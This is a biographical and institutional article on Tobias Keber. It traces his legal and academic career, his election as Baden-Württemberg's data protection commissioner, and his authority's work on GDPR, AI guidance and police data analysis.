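# Tobias Keber: from media law professor to data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg

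## Legal training, professorship and election as commissioner

Tobias Keber is a German lawyer who has been commissioner for data protection and freedom of information in Baden-Württemberg, a state in south-western Germany, since 1 July 2023. The German abbreviation LfDI refers to both the commissioner and the authority he runs. The authority checks how ministries, town halls, schools, companies and clubs in the state handle personal data, and oversees the public's right to see official records. Before his election, Keber taught media law at the Hochschule der Medien (HdM), a university of applied sciences in Stuttgart, the state capital. In 2026 he also chairs the Data Protection Conference (DSK), where Germany's federal and state data protection authorities agree common positions.

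### From Mainz to Stuttgart

Keber studied law at the Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz from 1994 to 2000. German lawyers take a first state examination at the end of their university course, complete about two years of practical training, and then take a second state examination, which qualifies them to become judges or attorneys. Keber's *Curriculum Vitae* dates his first examination to 2000 and his second to 2002. He joined the bar in 2003 and practised in the district of the Koblenz higher regional court until 2009.

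While practising law, he also worked from 2004 as a research assistant in Mainz, at Udo Fink's chair for public law, European law, international law and international economic law. He lectured on media and online law at the University of Koblenz-Landau from 2004, and on media law and political science at the Technical University of Braunschweig from 2007. In 2008 and 2009 he stood in for a professor at the Fachhochschule in Cologne, teaching business law with an emphasis on media and information technology. In the winter of 2008–09 he taught eleven hours a week in Cologne, six in Braunschweig and two for Koblenz-Landau, while still working in Mainz and practising law. In March 2009 he became *Akademischer Rat* in Mainz, a lecturer's post below the rank of professor. By then he had also taught abroad as a guest, including in Louisville, Kraków and Kyiv.

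His doctorate, from Mainz in 2008, has little to do with the field he later worked in. The thesis, *Der Begriff des Terrorismus im Völkerrecht*, deals with the concept of terrorism in international law. States have signed treaties against particular acts such as hijacking and hostage-taking but have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism. Peter Lang published the thesis in 2009, and that year it won the best dissertation prize of the Landesbank Rheinland-Pfalz, a regional state bank. Nearly everything else on his publication list up to then concerned media, the internet or data protection.

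Keber became a professor in Stuttgart between 2010 and 2017, but the exact year is unclear. His CV stops in the winter of 2009–10, before the appointment. In *IWM Workshop „Grundlagen Datenschutzrecht + Datenschutz in der Praxis“*, Keber (2017) introduced himself to an audience in Tübingen as professor of media law and media policy in the digital society, without giving a starting date. By then he also belonged to the HdM's Institute for Digital Ethics and chaired the scientific advisory board of the Gesellschaft für Datenschutz und Datensicherheit (GDD), a German association for data protection and data security.

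Keber had worked with the commissioner's office before he ran it. On 26 March 2019 the HdM hosted a panel discussion on data theft, doxxing (publishing someone's private details to harm them) and digital ethics, which the office helped to organise. The programme in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Diskussion mit Bundesjustizministerin Katarina Barley* (2019) lists Keber as moderator and four panellists: Barley, then federal justice minister, the commissioner Stefan Brink, the ethicist Petra Grimm and a student. It also lists Keber, Grimm and Oliver Zöllner as heads of the institute. Keber later contributed to Debus and Sicko's *Landesdatenschutzgesetz Baden-Württemberg* (2022), a commentary on the state data protection act, which governs the commissioner's election. He succeeded Brink as commissioner in 2023.

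### The law in brief

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply on 25 May 2018, six months after Keber gave the Tübingen workshop. It applies directly in every member state but lets national legislators set some rules of their own, especially for public bodies. Most of the disputes in Keber's later work depend on a few of its terms.

Personal data are any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. A name counts, and so do a customer number, location data or an online identifier, if someone can work out from them who the person is. "Processing" covers almost anything done with the data, from collecting them to deleting them. The "controller" is whoever decides why and how this happens, such as a company, a ministry or a sports club.

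Under the GDPR, a controller needs a legal basis to use personal data lawfully. The person may have consented, or the processing may be necessary for a contract, for a legal duty, to protect someone's vital interests or for a public task. The controller may also have a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the person concerned. Even with a legal basis, the controller must keep to a stated purpose and use no more data than that purpose needs.

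Article 25 adds the duty of data protection by design, which Keber discussed at length in Tübingen. Controllers must build protection into technology from the start, for instance by encrypting data or replacing names with codes. The article also requires default settings that use only the data necessary for the purpose. Keber said this second rule is meant to protect users who are less familiar with technology.

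The GDPR also applies to companies outside Europe. One example on his slides is a Canadian firm that sells pen holders online to customers in Germany. It has to comply even if it has no office in the EU. The same is true of a Chinese company that uses an analytics tool to observe how people in Germany shop.

### What the commissioner supervises

In Germany, a federal commissioner enforces these rules for federal authorities and providers of post and telecommunications services, while the states supervise most of the rest. In Baden-Württemberg, one authority covers both the state's own public bodies and private organisations. Its remit includes more than 11 million residents, 460,000 companies, almost 87,000 associations, 4,500 schools, 35 rural districts and 1,101 towns and municipalities, according to *Drucksache 17/9974* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025), a committee report from the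 state parliament. At the end of 2025 the authority had about 75 staff, the equivalent of 64.3 full-time posts. For 2025, LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2026) reported that complaints had risen by more than 90 percent within a year.

The commissioner's remit has gaps. The regional public broadcaster SWR has its own data protection commissioner. The state parliament (Landtag) also wanted to supervise data protection in its own affairs. Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Drucksache 17/9008* (2025), a bill of June 2025, included a power for parliament to set up its own supervisory body, since the job would otherwise stay with the commissioner.

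The authority is organised by area of responsibility. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's July 2023 organisation chart shows one department for internal security, justice, local government and video surveillance, one for health, social affairs and education, and one for private business. Others deal with technical security and freedom of information, and a separate office handles fines.

Anyone who thinks an organisation has misused their data can complain to the commissioner. The authority's powers come from Article 58 of the GDPR. To investigate, it can demand information and get access to data and premises. If it finds a problem, it can warn a controller about planned processing, reprimand one that has broken the law, order changes, have data erased, or restrict or ban the processing.

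It can also impose fines. For failures such as not reporting a data breach, the maximum is 10 million euros or 2 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For processing data without a legal basis or ignoring people's rights over their data, the maximum is 20 million euros or 4 percent. The authority's fines rarely come close to these limits. In 2020, under Brink, it fined the health insurer AOK Baden-Württemberg a little over 1.2 million euros.

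Keber told his Tübingen audience that federal authorities would stay exempt from fines. He left open whether universities would be exempt too, but was clear that the other Article 58 powers would apply to them in any case. Under the state act, as published in Gesetzblatt für Baden-Württemberg (2018), the commissioner must tell the authority that oversees a state agency about a breach, and give it a reasonable time to comment, before using most of the corrective powers. The commissioner can skip this step if the matter is urgent or there is an overriding public interest.

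When Keber took office, the authority had an open case involving the interior ministry. During disciplinary proceedings against the inspector of police, a top officer in the state force, the officer's lawyer wrote to the ministry proposing a personal conversation. The ministry passed the letter to a single journalist. The interior minister defended this as transparency, meant to avoid any impression of a backroom deal. In May 2022 the Social Democrats in the Landtag asked the commissioner for an assessment, and the authority could find no legal basis for handing the letter over. This account comes from *Tätigkeitsbericht des LfDI 2022* (2023), a note by the detectives' union BDK, which in July 2023 described the resulting Article 58 proceedings as pending but suspended.

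### Why the office is independent

A supervisor who took orders from the interior minister could hardly have pursued that case. This is why supervisors of public bodies need independence, but EU law also requires it for the supervision of private firms. In March 2010, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Germany because its states had kept private-sector supervisors under government oversight. The judges pointed out that a state government can have its own interest in lax supervision. It may do business with a company, want the company's data for tax or police purposes, or wish to protect a firm that matters to the regional economy. The GDPR now requires every member state to have at least one supervisory authority, which must act with complete independence.

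Under the state act, the commissioner heads a supreme state authority, on a level with the ministries, and is subject only to the law. The staff take instructions from the commissioner alone. Members of the Landtag may put questions to the commissioner, who need not answer if doing so would impair the office's independence. The same limit applies when the state's court of audit examines the office's accounts. The president of the Landtag can remove a commissioner only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the job's requirements, and two-thirds of all members of the Landtag must agree.

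The act bars the commissioner from holding any other salaried office, practising another trade or profession, sitting on company boards, belonging to a government or parliament, or giving paid expert opinions outside court. Keber therefore could not remain a salaried professor while in the post.

Politicians can still influence the authority in two ways. Only the state government can propose a candidate for commissioner, so the ministries have a say in who will supervise them. The Landtag also passes the authority's budget.

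### The succession to Stefan Brink

Brink, a former judge, had taken office on 1 January 2017, and his six-year term ended at the end of 2022. The act allowed him to be re-elected twice. Neither the Landtag's minutes of the 2023 election nor Keber's first foreword as commissioner explains why Brink did not serve again. No successor was ready, and the post stayed vacant for six months.

The GDPR lays down when a commissioner's term ends but has no rule for a vacancy, as Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt (2022) noted in a legal opinion for another German state. Under Baden-Württemberg's act, the authority's senior official takes over all the commissioner's rights and duties during a vacancy, with the same guarantee of independence. That official was Jan Wacke. Keber later described the wait for a new head as a time of uncertainty, and thanked Wacke, in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz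 2023* (2024), for handing over a motivated authority. The thanks seem deserved, since in July 2023 Wacke was still running the department for health, social affairs and education on top of his role as senior official, and the internal security department had no head.

On 17 May 2023 the state's minister-president, Winfried Kretschmann, wrote to the Landtag that his government proposed Keber. The vote followed a week later, on 24 May. The act rules out a debate, so no party explained its position, and the ballot was secret. Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Plenarprotokoll 17/65* (2023) gives the result:

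| Votes in the election of 24 May 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| For Keber | 117 |
| Against | 8 |
| Abstentions | 8 |
| Total | 133 |

Keber won 88 percent of the votes, and all the parliamentary groups applauded him as he sat in the visitors' gallery. Posts like these tend to be filled by broad majorities, so his margin was not unusual. Brink had won 108 of 125 votes in 2016, or 86 percent, and on the day of Keber's election the Landtag also approved a new president of the court of audit with 111 of 134 votes. Still, the result means that Keber did not come into office as the candidate of a narrow governing majority.

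Keber took office on 1 July 2023. His six-year term runs until mid-2029, and the act permits two further terms. The Landtag elected him only as commissioner for data protection, but he is also commissioner for freedom of information because the state's freedom of information act gives that task to the same person.

In his first foreword, written after about seven months in the job, Keber said he wanted data protection that was balanced enough to make new technology possible, effective enough to secure European values in the age of AI, and understandable to ordinary people. He also wanted the office to give more advice of a general kind, because it could not advise every company and public body individually. Within two weeks of starting, he debated the future of data protection and the EU's planned AI Act with Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament. His first weeks also included the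 authority's second "AI week" and a cooking shift at a staff health day, and he had to consider for the first time what fine is appropriate for someone who secretly tracks their partner.

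## Academic writing on internet law, data protection and digital ethics

Keber started publishing in 2004, a year after he joined the bar. His first two articles, on spam and eBay, appeared in JurPC, a German online journal on law and computing.

### Spam, eBay and the law of the internet

The full title of Keber's 2004 article, as given in his CV, mentions news on spam, a "long-awaited" ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, an EU directive and a reform of German competition law, followed by the question of whether the confirmation e-mail in the double opt-in procedure is now unlawful as well.

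Double opt-in is a way of checking that a person really wants a newsletter. Suppose someone types Anna's e-mail address into the sign-up form of a shoe shop. The shop sends her one e-mail with a link and adds her to its mailing list only if she clicks on it. If a stranger entered her address, Anna can ignore the message and will hear nothing more. But the shop has still sent her an e-mail she never asked for.

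This became a legal problem in 2004 because the rules on consent were getting stricter. The long-awaited ruling is presumably the Bundesgerichtshof's *E-Mail-Werbung* (2004), handed down on 11 March. The court held that unsolicited e-mail advertising is generally unfair competition. It allowed exceptions if the recipient had agreed, expressly or by conduct, or if there were concrete reasons to think a business recipient would be interested. That ruling still applied the old law. Mohr (2006) recounts in *Internetspezifische Wettbewerbsverstöße* that the new competition act took effect on 8 July 2004, with no transition period, and contained Germany's first express statutory rule on e-mail advertising.

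A sender therefore needs consent before writing, but uses the confirmation e-mail to check whether the recipient has consented. If that e-mail counts as advertising, the law bars senders from using the most careful method of compliance.

German courts have since disagreed about whether a confirmation e-mail is unlawful advertising. According to Osborne Clarke's *Does getting double opt-in break German opt-in rules*, a Munich court decided in November 2006 that people have to put up with a single confirmation e-mail, since no more will follow if they ignore it. The Munich Court of Appeals took the opposite view in 2012, as did the Berlin Regional Court in 2019. But in April 2022 the local court in Kassel found that a confirmation e-mail alone is not unlawful advertising, according to Mondaq's *Kassel Local Court*. The question Keber had picked was therefore still unsettled 18 years later.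 He returned to the subject in 2005 with a talk in Freiburg on unsolicited e-mail advertising before and after the reform.

The eBay article, also from 2005, discusses a decision of the local court in Lahnstein, a small town near Koblenz, where Keber was practising law. It sets the decision in context and refers in its title to "bargains and castles in the air in cyberspace".

Around 2010, Keber covered internet law much more broadly in a chapter of about 50 pages for a media law handbook by Cole, Heer-Reißmann and colleagues. One heading reads "The internet – not a medium". The chapter covers when a country may apply its own law to events abroad, orders requiring internet providers to block content, and domain name disputes. It also discusses who is liable for links, forum posts, online auctions and unencrypted Wi-Fi. Keber left data protection to another contributor, Stephanie Schiedermair,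 although he had written another handbook's entry on it in 2007.

### Employee surveillance

In 2009 Keber published a chapter on two corporate scandals of the previous year. The discount chain Lidl had used detectives to watch its shop staff, and Deutsche Telekom had searched phone records to find out who was leaking information to journalists. The chapter's title names both cases and includes the question of whether Germany needs an employee data protection act.

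Surveillance at work is a hard case for data protection law because consent, the most familiar legal basis, is weak when employees depend on their jobs and can rarely refuse freely. The GDPR did not settle the matter, since Article 88 lets member states make their own rules for employment. Germany used that option when it adapted its law to the GDPR in 2017, as Keber (2017) told a workshop audience in Tübingen in *Grundlagen Datenschutzrecht + Datenschutz in der Praxis*.

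### Article 25: data protection by design and by default

Keber also wrote a commentary on Article 25 of the GDPR. German legal commentaries explain a statute phrase by phrase, and judges and lawyers rely on them heavily. He went through Article 25 in much the same way in Tübingen.

Keber traced the idea of making technology help enforce the law to the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who coined the phrase "code is law", and to the Canadian privacy regulator Ann Cavoukian. Cavoukian's principles include preventing harm instead of repairing it, and protecting privacy without giving up functionality.

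Article 25(1) of the GDPR requires data protection by design. This duty binds the controller from the planning stage until deletion, but not manufacturers, whom the GDPR merely "encourages". A school that buys a learning platform is therefore responsible for how the platform is built, though the school probably had no say in the programming. This looks like the biggest weakness of Article 25, because a small controller can often do little more than choose another product.

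The controller has to weigh the risk to people against the cost and the state of the art. Keber placed the state of the art at the upper end of what is technically possible and proven in practice. Because it keeps changing, a company cannot simply point to an established information security standard such as ISO 27001. He reported that most commentators count only the initial cost of a measure, not its running costs. He also warned that pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), the only measure Article 25 names, is not enough by itself.

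This reading is demanding, but Keber also gave controllers considerable room to choose their measures, and they do not have to take disproportionate ones. Supervisory authorities and courts can still review the choice, so a controller should be able to explain it.

Keber thought public bodies should set an example, and he cited the Baden-Württemberg commissioner's office, which he now runs. Before it began using Twitter, the office had published guidelines on social networks and carried out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned.

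The second paragraph, on data protection by default, concerns users' tendency to keep the settings they find. Because they usually do, whoever chooses the settings largely decides what happens to the data. Keber added that it matters whether a company merely refrains from using data or never collects them. The rule limits how much data the controller collects, how deeply it analyses them, how long it keeps them and who can see them.

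His example was the sign-up process of a social network. A new user has 300 contacts stored on his phone, and the network wants them so that it can suggest friends. It may not take them as part of the registration. It has to ask separately, and a box that is already ticked does not count as consent. The contacts stay on the phone unless the user ticks the box himself. If he does, data protection by design means that the network should already have planned how to encrypt the contacts, which staff can see them and when to delete them.

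Keber's own explanation shows a gap in this, because what is "necessary" depends on the purpose, and the controller chooses the purpose. A network whose stated purpose is to suggest friends needs more data by default than one that only delivers messages. The GDPR requires the purpose to be specific and legitimate, but Article 25 does little to stop a company from choosing one that needs a lot of data.

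### Cars and students

In Stuttgart, Keber applied these questions to particular technologies. In 2017 he listed two current research projects. KoFFI (*Kooperative Fahrer-Fahrzeug-Interaktion*) was about cooperation between drivers and vehicles. LAPS was about learning analytics, the evaluation of student data, in connection with exam performance and success at university.

Both fields raise the question of how much a system may observe a person in order to help. A partly automated car needs data about the driver's state, which an insurer or the police could also want after an accident. With learning analytics, a university could offer support to students who are likely to fail, but the forecast might also discourage them or influence their teachers.

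Keber's workshop included a test that fits the second case. European data protection authorities had drawn up nine signs of risky processing, including scoring people, monitoring them systematically, combining data sets in ways they would not expect and using new technology. Processing that shows two of these signs generally requires an impact assessment. A system that combines several university databases to score students on their chances would probably need one.

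### From ethics to law, and back

Keber makes his most general argument in his introduction to *Das Recht der Daten im Kontext der Digitalen Ethik* (2024), an open-access volume that opens a series on data, law and digital ethics. He edited it with his predecessor Stefan Brink, his Institute for Digital Ethics colleagues Petra Grimm and Oliver Zöllner, and Clarissa Henning, who works for him at the authority.

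Keber begins with the fashion for ethics in the late 2010s. A large consultancy declared digital ethics one of the ten most important technology trends for 2019, without saying how it differed from data ethics or AI ethics. By 2020 the organisation AlgorithmWatch had counted 167 sets of ethical guidelines, most of them on AI alone. Governments appointed many advisory panels, including a German commission that produced 20 rules for automated driving. Then the EU turned to legislation, with the Data Governance Act, the Data Act and the AI Act. Keber asks whether law is now replacing ethics as the tool for dealing with conflicts over technology.

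Critics call digital ethics a toothless tiger and say that companies use their guidelines for "ethics washing", to look responsible without committing to anything. Keber concedes that this is partly true, but he is more interested in the advisory panels. He finds that they contradict each other. They work with different ideas of technology and of how ethics relates to law, and some of them meet in private.

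Keber argues that this matters even though nobody has to follow the experts' advice. When a government publicly appoints experts and they make detailed recommendations, these still affect the political debate.

Keber thinks part of the trouble is that ethical values are too abstract to apply easily. He says law can have the same problem, and gives Article 25 as an example. Keber, who had written a commentary on the article, writes that four years after it began to apply, companies still did not know exactly how to comply, even though they could be fined. He still values it as a meeting point of ethics, law and technology because it makes engineers build legal requirements into their products. He would like them to do the same with ethical values, an approach he calls "ethics by design".

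Keber proposes "Digital Ethics by Process", a minimum standard for all the panels. It could limit how many members are close to politics, the state or industry. Panels would document how they reached their decisions and state their assumptions about technology and law. He also doubts that they should always seek consensus, because this may hinder thorough ethical reflection. His model for openness is the British Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which published its recommendations on online targeting and explained how it reached them.

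The proposal is sensible but modest. Better procedures would make it easier to see why two panels disagree, and harder for a government to fill one with friendly experts. They would not make anyone follow the advice, and they would do nothing about ethics washing by companies, the criticism that Keber had partly conceded. He does not say who would set the standard or what would happen to a panel that ignored it.

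### The guide to the AI Act

As commissioner, Keber returned to practical handbooks. Schwartmann, Keber and Zenner's *KI-Verordnung*, a guide to the AI Act, came out in German around the time the Act entered into force in August 2024. The English edition, *AI Act*, has 322 pages. It is usually dated 2024, but the Austrian bookshop Falter lists it under 13 January 2025.

Keber had known Rolf Schwartmann since at least 2007, when they edited a collection of media law texts together. A year later, Keber stood in as a professor at the Cologne research centre that Schwartmann heads. Schwartmann also chairs the GDD, the data protection association whose scientific advisory board Keber used to lead. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament whom Keber debated in his first weeks as commissioner.

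The book is for people who have to apply the Act at work. According to the preface, as excerpted by Lehmanns, it is largely "by practitioners for practitioners". It covers uses of AI in biometric identification, education and employment, as well as penalties and orders by data protection authorities. According to the blurb at preigu, it also covers liability and includes checklists for companies. The contributors include a judge, a senior cybercrime prosecutor, a lawyer from the German AI company Aleph Alpha and Marit Hansen, the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein.

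Keber was one of three editors and one of many authors. He and Zenner wrote the passages on two exceptions from the Act, one for AI systems that serve only scientific research and development and the other for systems with exclusively military purposes. Each passage is about a page long, according to Lehmanns' table of contents. The research exception matters to universities like the one where he taught, but it does not exempt them from the GDPR. For example, a laboratory that trains a model on patient records still needs a legal basis for using them.

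## Guidance on AI, police data analysis and enforcement since 2023

The GDPR contains no special rules for AI, so a company that wants to train a model on its customers' records has to work out how the general rules apply. Within five months of Keber taking office, his authority published a discussion paper on the legal basis for processing personal data with AI. The first version, *Rechtsgrundlagen im Datenschutz beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), is dated 7 November 2023. It came out on 13 November with a call for comments, according to DataGuidance's *LfDI Baden-Württemberg invites public comments on AI discussion paper* (2023).

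The law firm Scheja und Partner objected in its reply, *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionspapier* (2024), that the authority had not explained in detail which AI systems it meant, although these differ greatly. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's version 2.0 (17 October 2024) separates the stages of an AI system's life more clearly and has a much longer part on legitimate interests. It still uses "AI" for every kind of machine learning, so it only partly addresses the firm's objection.

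The authority calls the paper a work in progress and warns that even the second version may soon be outdated. The paper also leaves out data protection by design, the subject Keber knows best, as well as bias, data security and people's rights over their data.

### How the discussion paper works

A controller first has to find out whether personal data are involved. This is often easy for training data but harder for a finished model. The Hamburg and Danish authorities hold that large language models contain no personal data. Keber's authority does not take a side, but argues that either way, whoever offers a model to the public must look at the whole system and check whether users can extract personal data from it.

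This depends partly on what users type. The authority would hold a provider responsible only for prompts that the provider could reasonably expect. It distinguishes between a prompt that asks who a named person is and one that also gives the person's date of birth, birthplace and home town and asks what they are accused of doing on a certain day. In the second case, the user has already supplied most of the identifying information.

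An AI model may also count as personal data itself if attacks on it are reasonably likely, considering their cost and the available technology. Membership inference attacks are attempts to find out whose data were in the training set, while model inversion attacks are attempts to reconstruct information about the training data from what the model has learned. Because the answer can change over time, the authority advises controllers to check again regularly.

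The next step is to identify the stage of processing. The paper lists five: collecting training data, training, making the system available, using it, and using its output. Each needs its own legal basis. The use of output is easy to overlook. For example, a chatbot's draft letter may contain no personal data until a clerk adds a name and address, which starts new processing.

Then the controller has to determine who is responsible. If a publisher gives a data set to an AI developer who alone decides how to use it, each is responsible for its own part. Two companies that pool their data to train a common system are probably jointly responsible. A cloud provider that runs a diagnostic system purely on a clinic's instructions is only a processor and can rely on the clinic's legal basis. But if the provider also uses the clinic's data to improve its product, it pursues its own purposes and needs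 its own legal basis.

Only then does the controller choose a legal basis. The main options look like this:

| Legal basis | Where it can work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Account data of a known user | Data scraped from the internet, because the developer usually cannot ask the people concerned |
| Contract | Training a voice generator on the customer's own voice | Using the same recordings to improve the provider's general model |
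| Vital interests | Using AI to help save an unresponsive emergency patient | Training a system |
| Legitimate interests | Most uses by private organisations, if their interests are not outweighed | Public bodies carrying out their tasks |

Consent is also a problem in training because people can withdraw it, and the developer may then have to delete their data from a model that no longer works properly without that data. The authority considers legitimate interests especially suitable as a legal basis for most AI processing, but concedes that this basis offers limited legal certainty because the controller has to weigh the interests again in each case.

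### An example: filming traffic

The authority applies this weighing to driver assistance systems, using the example of a carmaker that sends out cars with cameras to collect training images. The images show recognisable pedestrians, so they are personal data. The processing stages are collection and training, and the carmaker is responsible because it decides why and how to film. It cannot ask every passer-by for consent and has no contract with them, so the remaining legal basis is legitimate interests.

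Developing a better assistance system is a legitimate interest, but the carmaker must show that it needs real images because synthetic or anonymised ones would not do. It must also weigh its interest against that of people who want to move about in public unobserved. The carmaker's case is stronger if the system improves road safety, if it only needs to label someone as a cyclist without identifying them, if the cameras catch people only briefly, and if the images are pseudonymised. Guests outside a café have a stronger case against being filmed than people crossing the road, since they are not taking part in traffic and need not expect a car to record them. The carmaker should also avoid filming children unless it needs the images to protect them.

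If the carmaker passes this test, it may train the system, but it must repeat the steps for any personal data the finished product uses in a customer's car.

### Stricter rules for public bodies

A town hall cannot rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks. It needs a basis in law, and the general clause in the state data protection act covers only minor intrusions. The data protection authority thinks that an AI system may exceed that limit simply because nobody can fully explain how it works. Saving time or money is not enough to justify using the system.

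The authority is firmer on video surveillance. The state's police act expressly lets the police analyse certain video images with AI, and the authority concludes that the Landtag would have written a similar permission for other public bodies if it had wanted one. Schools may use AI to support individual learning, but they may not train it on pupils' data or let it give marks.

The state has since added a section on AI, § 3a, to its data protection act. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's guide *KI-Einsatz durch die Verwaltung* (June 2026) explains that the application of § 3a depends on the purpose. Sometimes AI is merely a working tool of the administration, but in other cases the use of personal data is significant enough in itself to require a specific law.

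### The Cologne ruling on Meta

In May 2025 the discussion paper played a part in a court case. Meta planned to start training its AI on 27 May on the public data of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. It relied on legitimate interests and let users object instead of asking for their consent. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May, according to heise online's *Meta may use user data for AI training*.

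The Cologne Higher Regional Court rejected the application on 23 May. After a preliminary review, it found no breach of the GDPR or of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms (Digital Policy Alert, *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision finding Meta’s use of public*, 2025). The ruling is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025). But the court had only 11 days to decide, and it ruled only on the urgent application.

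LfDI Baden-Württemberg writes in its 2025 activity report, *41. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, that its discussion paper was important to the court's reasoning. It says the court also drew on an opinion by the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities work together, and on the EU Court of Justice's case law on search engines.

Some passages in the paper would have helped Meta. The authority argues that developers of language models want to capture how language works, not facts about particular people. A detail that occurs only once in a huge data set will probably not reappear unchanged in the output. People who publish something online may also have to expect others to reuse it. But the paper also contains arguments for the other side. Training a language model may be more intrusive than training a conventional statistical model because people lose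 control over their data and cannot see what happens to it. People also have less reason to expect the reuse of data that somebody else posted about them. The authority says that no general verdict on language models is possible, so relying on the paper did not require the court to side with Meta.

### ONKIDA and the working group on AI

By then many regulators had published guidance on AI, and controllers had trouble finding their way around it. The authority's answer is ONKIDA, short for *Orientierungshilfen-Navigator KI & Datenschutz*. It is a large table. The ten rows cover requirements of the GDPR:

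- accuracy
- data minimisation and purpose limitation
- whether data are personal
- legal bases
- responsibility
- transparency
- access and erasure
- automated decisions
- data protection by design
- impact assessments

The columns of the November 2025 version list 13 guidance documents, including ones from France, Austria and the United Kingdom. Each cell shows whether a document covers a requirement and on which page. Someone who has to delete a person's data from an AI system can read along one row and open the relevant passages. The authority gave its own discussion paper a minus for impact assessments and a half mark for data protection by design.

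ONKIDA helps readers find what the regulators wrote, but they still have to compare the texts themselves. The authority considers the regulators' interpretations largely uniform. They largely agree on the broad principles, but less on whether a language model contains personal data.

The DSK's working group on AI is responsible for developing common positions within Germany. Keber's authority and its counterpart in Rhineland-Palatinate co-chair the group, an arrangement announced in November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *LfDI Baden-Württemberg and LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz take co-chairmanship of DSK AI working group* (2024). The group started work in early 2025, and its first guidance paper came out that October.

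The paper is about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A company that uses this method keeps its own reference documents in a searchable database. When an employee asks a question, the system finds matching passages and adds them to the prompt for a language model, which writes the answer. This can reduce invented answers and show where the information came from. The company can delete a document from the database and often run a smaller model on its own computers.

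The regulators also point out that personal data inside the language model remain hard to delete when RAG is used, and that RAG does not remedy a developer's unlawful training of the model. Still, RAG can lower the risk to people, which may decide the balancing test in favour of a company that relies on legitimate interests.

### MindBW and AI regulatory sandboxes

Keber's authority also co-founded MindBW, a network for AI projects. Its members include health researchers, the Institute for Digital Ethics and an applied AI institute in Heilbronn. In an interview with heise online, *Data protection protects the weaker against powerful actors*, Keber said the network was still being developed and had a working core team.

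The network focuses mainly on AI regulatory sandboxes. Baden-Württemberg already has more than 20 "real-world laboratories" for testing new technology. In Keber's view, the new sandboxes differ from these in the legal effect the AI Act gives them. In certain cases, developers may use personal data in a sandbox for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. For instance, a hospital might be able to train a diagnostic system on scans it made to treat patients.

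Keber argues that sandboxes give companies and researchers a protected place to experiment and, at the end, a report on what is permissible. The authority also learns things it can use in its everyday work. When asked whether so much freedom invites abuse, he said no, because every project has a plan, milestones and a fixed duration. Earlier laboratories had shown that endless testing can be a problem.

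A deadline addresses only part of the concern, because a project can misuse data before its time runs out. Article 59 of the AI Act addresses it better by requiring developers who reuse personal data to meet every condition on a list, including working in an isolated environment and deleting the data afterwards. Neither safeguard removes the difficulty that an authority may later have to investigate a project it has helped.

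### The police analysis law

Keber has been much more critical of a law that lets the state police search and analyse data across their databases. The Landtag added it to the police act in November 2025 as § 47a. Until then, information from different investigations was stored in separate systems. The police may now combine their incident and case records with data from police information systems and exchanges with other forces, and use software to evaluate them. The platform is abbreviated as VeRA, and its software comes from the American company Palantir.

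Keber accepts that the police need modern tools. He also accepts that a legislature may permit this kind of analysis, as the Federal Constitutional Court made clear in its February 2023 ruling on HessenDATA, a similar system in the state of Hesse. But the law has to specify which data the police may use, how much and by what method. § 47a does some of this, allowing more or less data depending on the situation and excluding some sources altogether.

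Keber sent his objections to the government in writing and presented them in person to the Landtag's petitions committee on 6 November. The activity report describes three objections.

The first is that the law names types of police systems, but the police decide what data they store in them. Depending on the technical set-up, any note in a case file could become searchable across the state.

The second is about people who have nothing to do with a crime. Under the law, the analysis should leave out "uninvolved" persons as far as possible, but neither the text nor the official explanation defines the word, so it is unclear whether a witness or a neighbour who called the police counts as uninvolved.

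The third point is about AI. The law requires police officers to make the final assessment and bars the police from using discriminatory algorithms. But it permits automated evaluation without specifying the purposes it may serve or which preliminary decisions a machine may make.

All three are mainly about who decides. Keber thinks the Landtag should settle such questions itself when a measure intrudes so deeply into people's rights, but § 47a leaves much of this to the executive. An administrative regulation is supposed to sort the data into categories and determine which officers get access, and it will probably also determine who counts as uninvolved. At the end of 2025 the authority had not yet seen the regulation, although it was already advising on the technical side.

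The authority's three objections did not prevail, and it still raises them all against the law as passed. It had more success with another addition to the police act. When someone dials the emergency number 110, a newer technology automatically sends the police the caller's location, whether or not they need it. The authority argued that this required its own legal provision, which the interior ministry drafted and the Landtag passed. However, the police needed this legal basis anyway, whereas on § 47a Keber was asking for limits on what they could do.

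### More complaints, less individual advice

In 2025 the authority commented on 142 laws, regulations and administrative rules. Its other work has changed considerably since Keber took over, as the figures from LfDI Baden-Württemberg show:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 3,817 | 4,034 | 7,673 |
| Inspections | 71 | 54 | 33 |
| Written consultations | 1,682 | 1,360 | 934 |
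| Fine proceedings | 185 | 243 | 314 |

Complaints also rose elsewhere in Germany, but less steeply. For 2025, heise online reports increases of 62 percent in Hamburg and around 50 percent in Berlin, where the commissioner noticed that many people had used AI chatbots to help write their complaints.

Written consultations fell by 44 percent in two years, which is awkward for a commissioner who emphasises advice. The authority says that complaints and more complex tasks take up all its capacity, and that losing three temporary posts for work with schools hurt its advisory work. It does not directly link these pressures to the fall in consultations, and they fit only the second year's decline. Consultations had already fallen by 19 percent in 2024, when complaints had barely risen and the posts still existed.

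Some of the decline may be deliberate, since Keber had wanted more general advice from the start. A discussion paper or training course can reach many people without adding to the number of written consultations. But the authority regrets that it could not support schools as before, just as their use of AI was increasing their need for help.

Inspections fell by more than half, while fine proceedings rose by 70 percent. Together with the complaints, this suggests that the authority increasingly reacts to reported problems and has less time to look for them itself.

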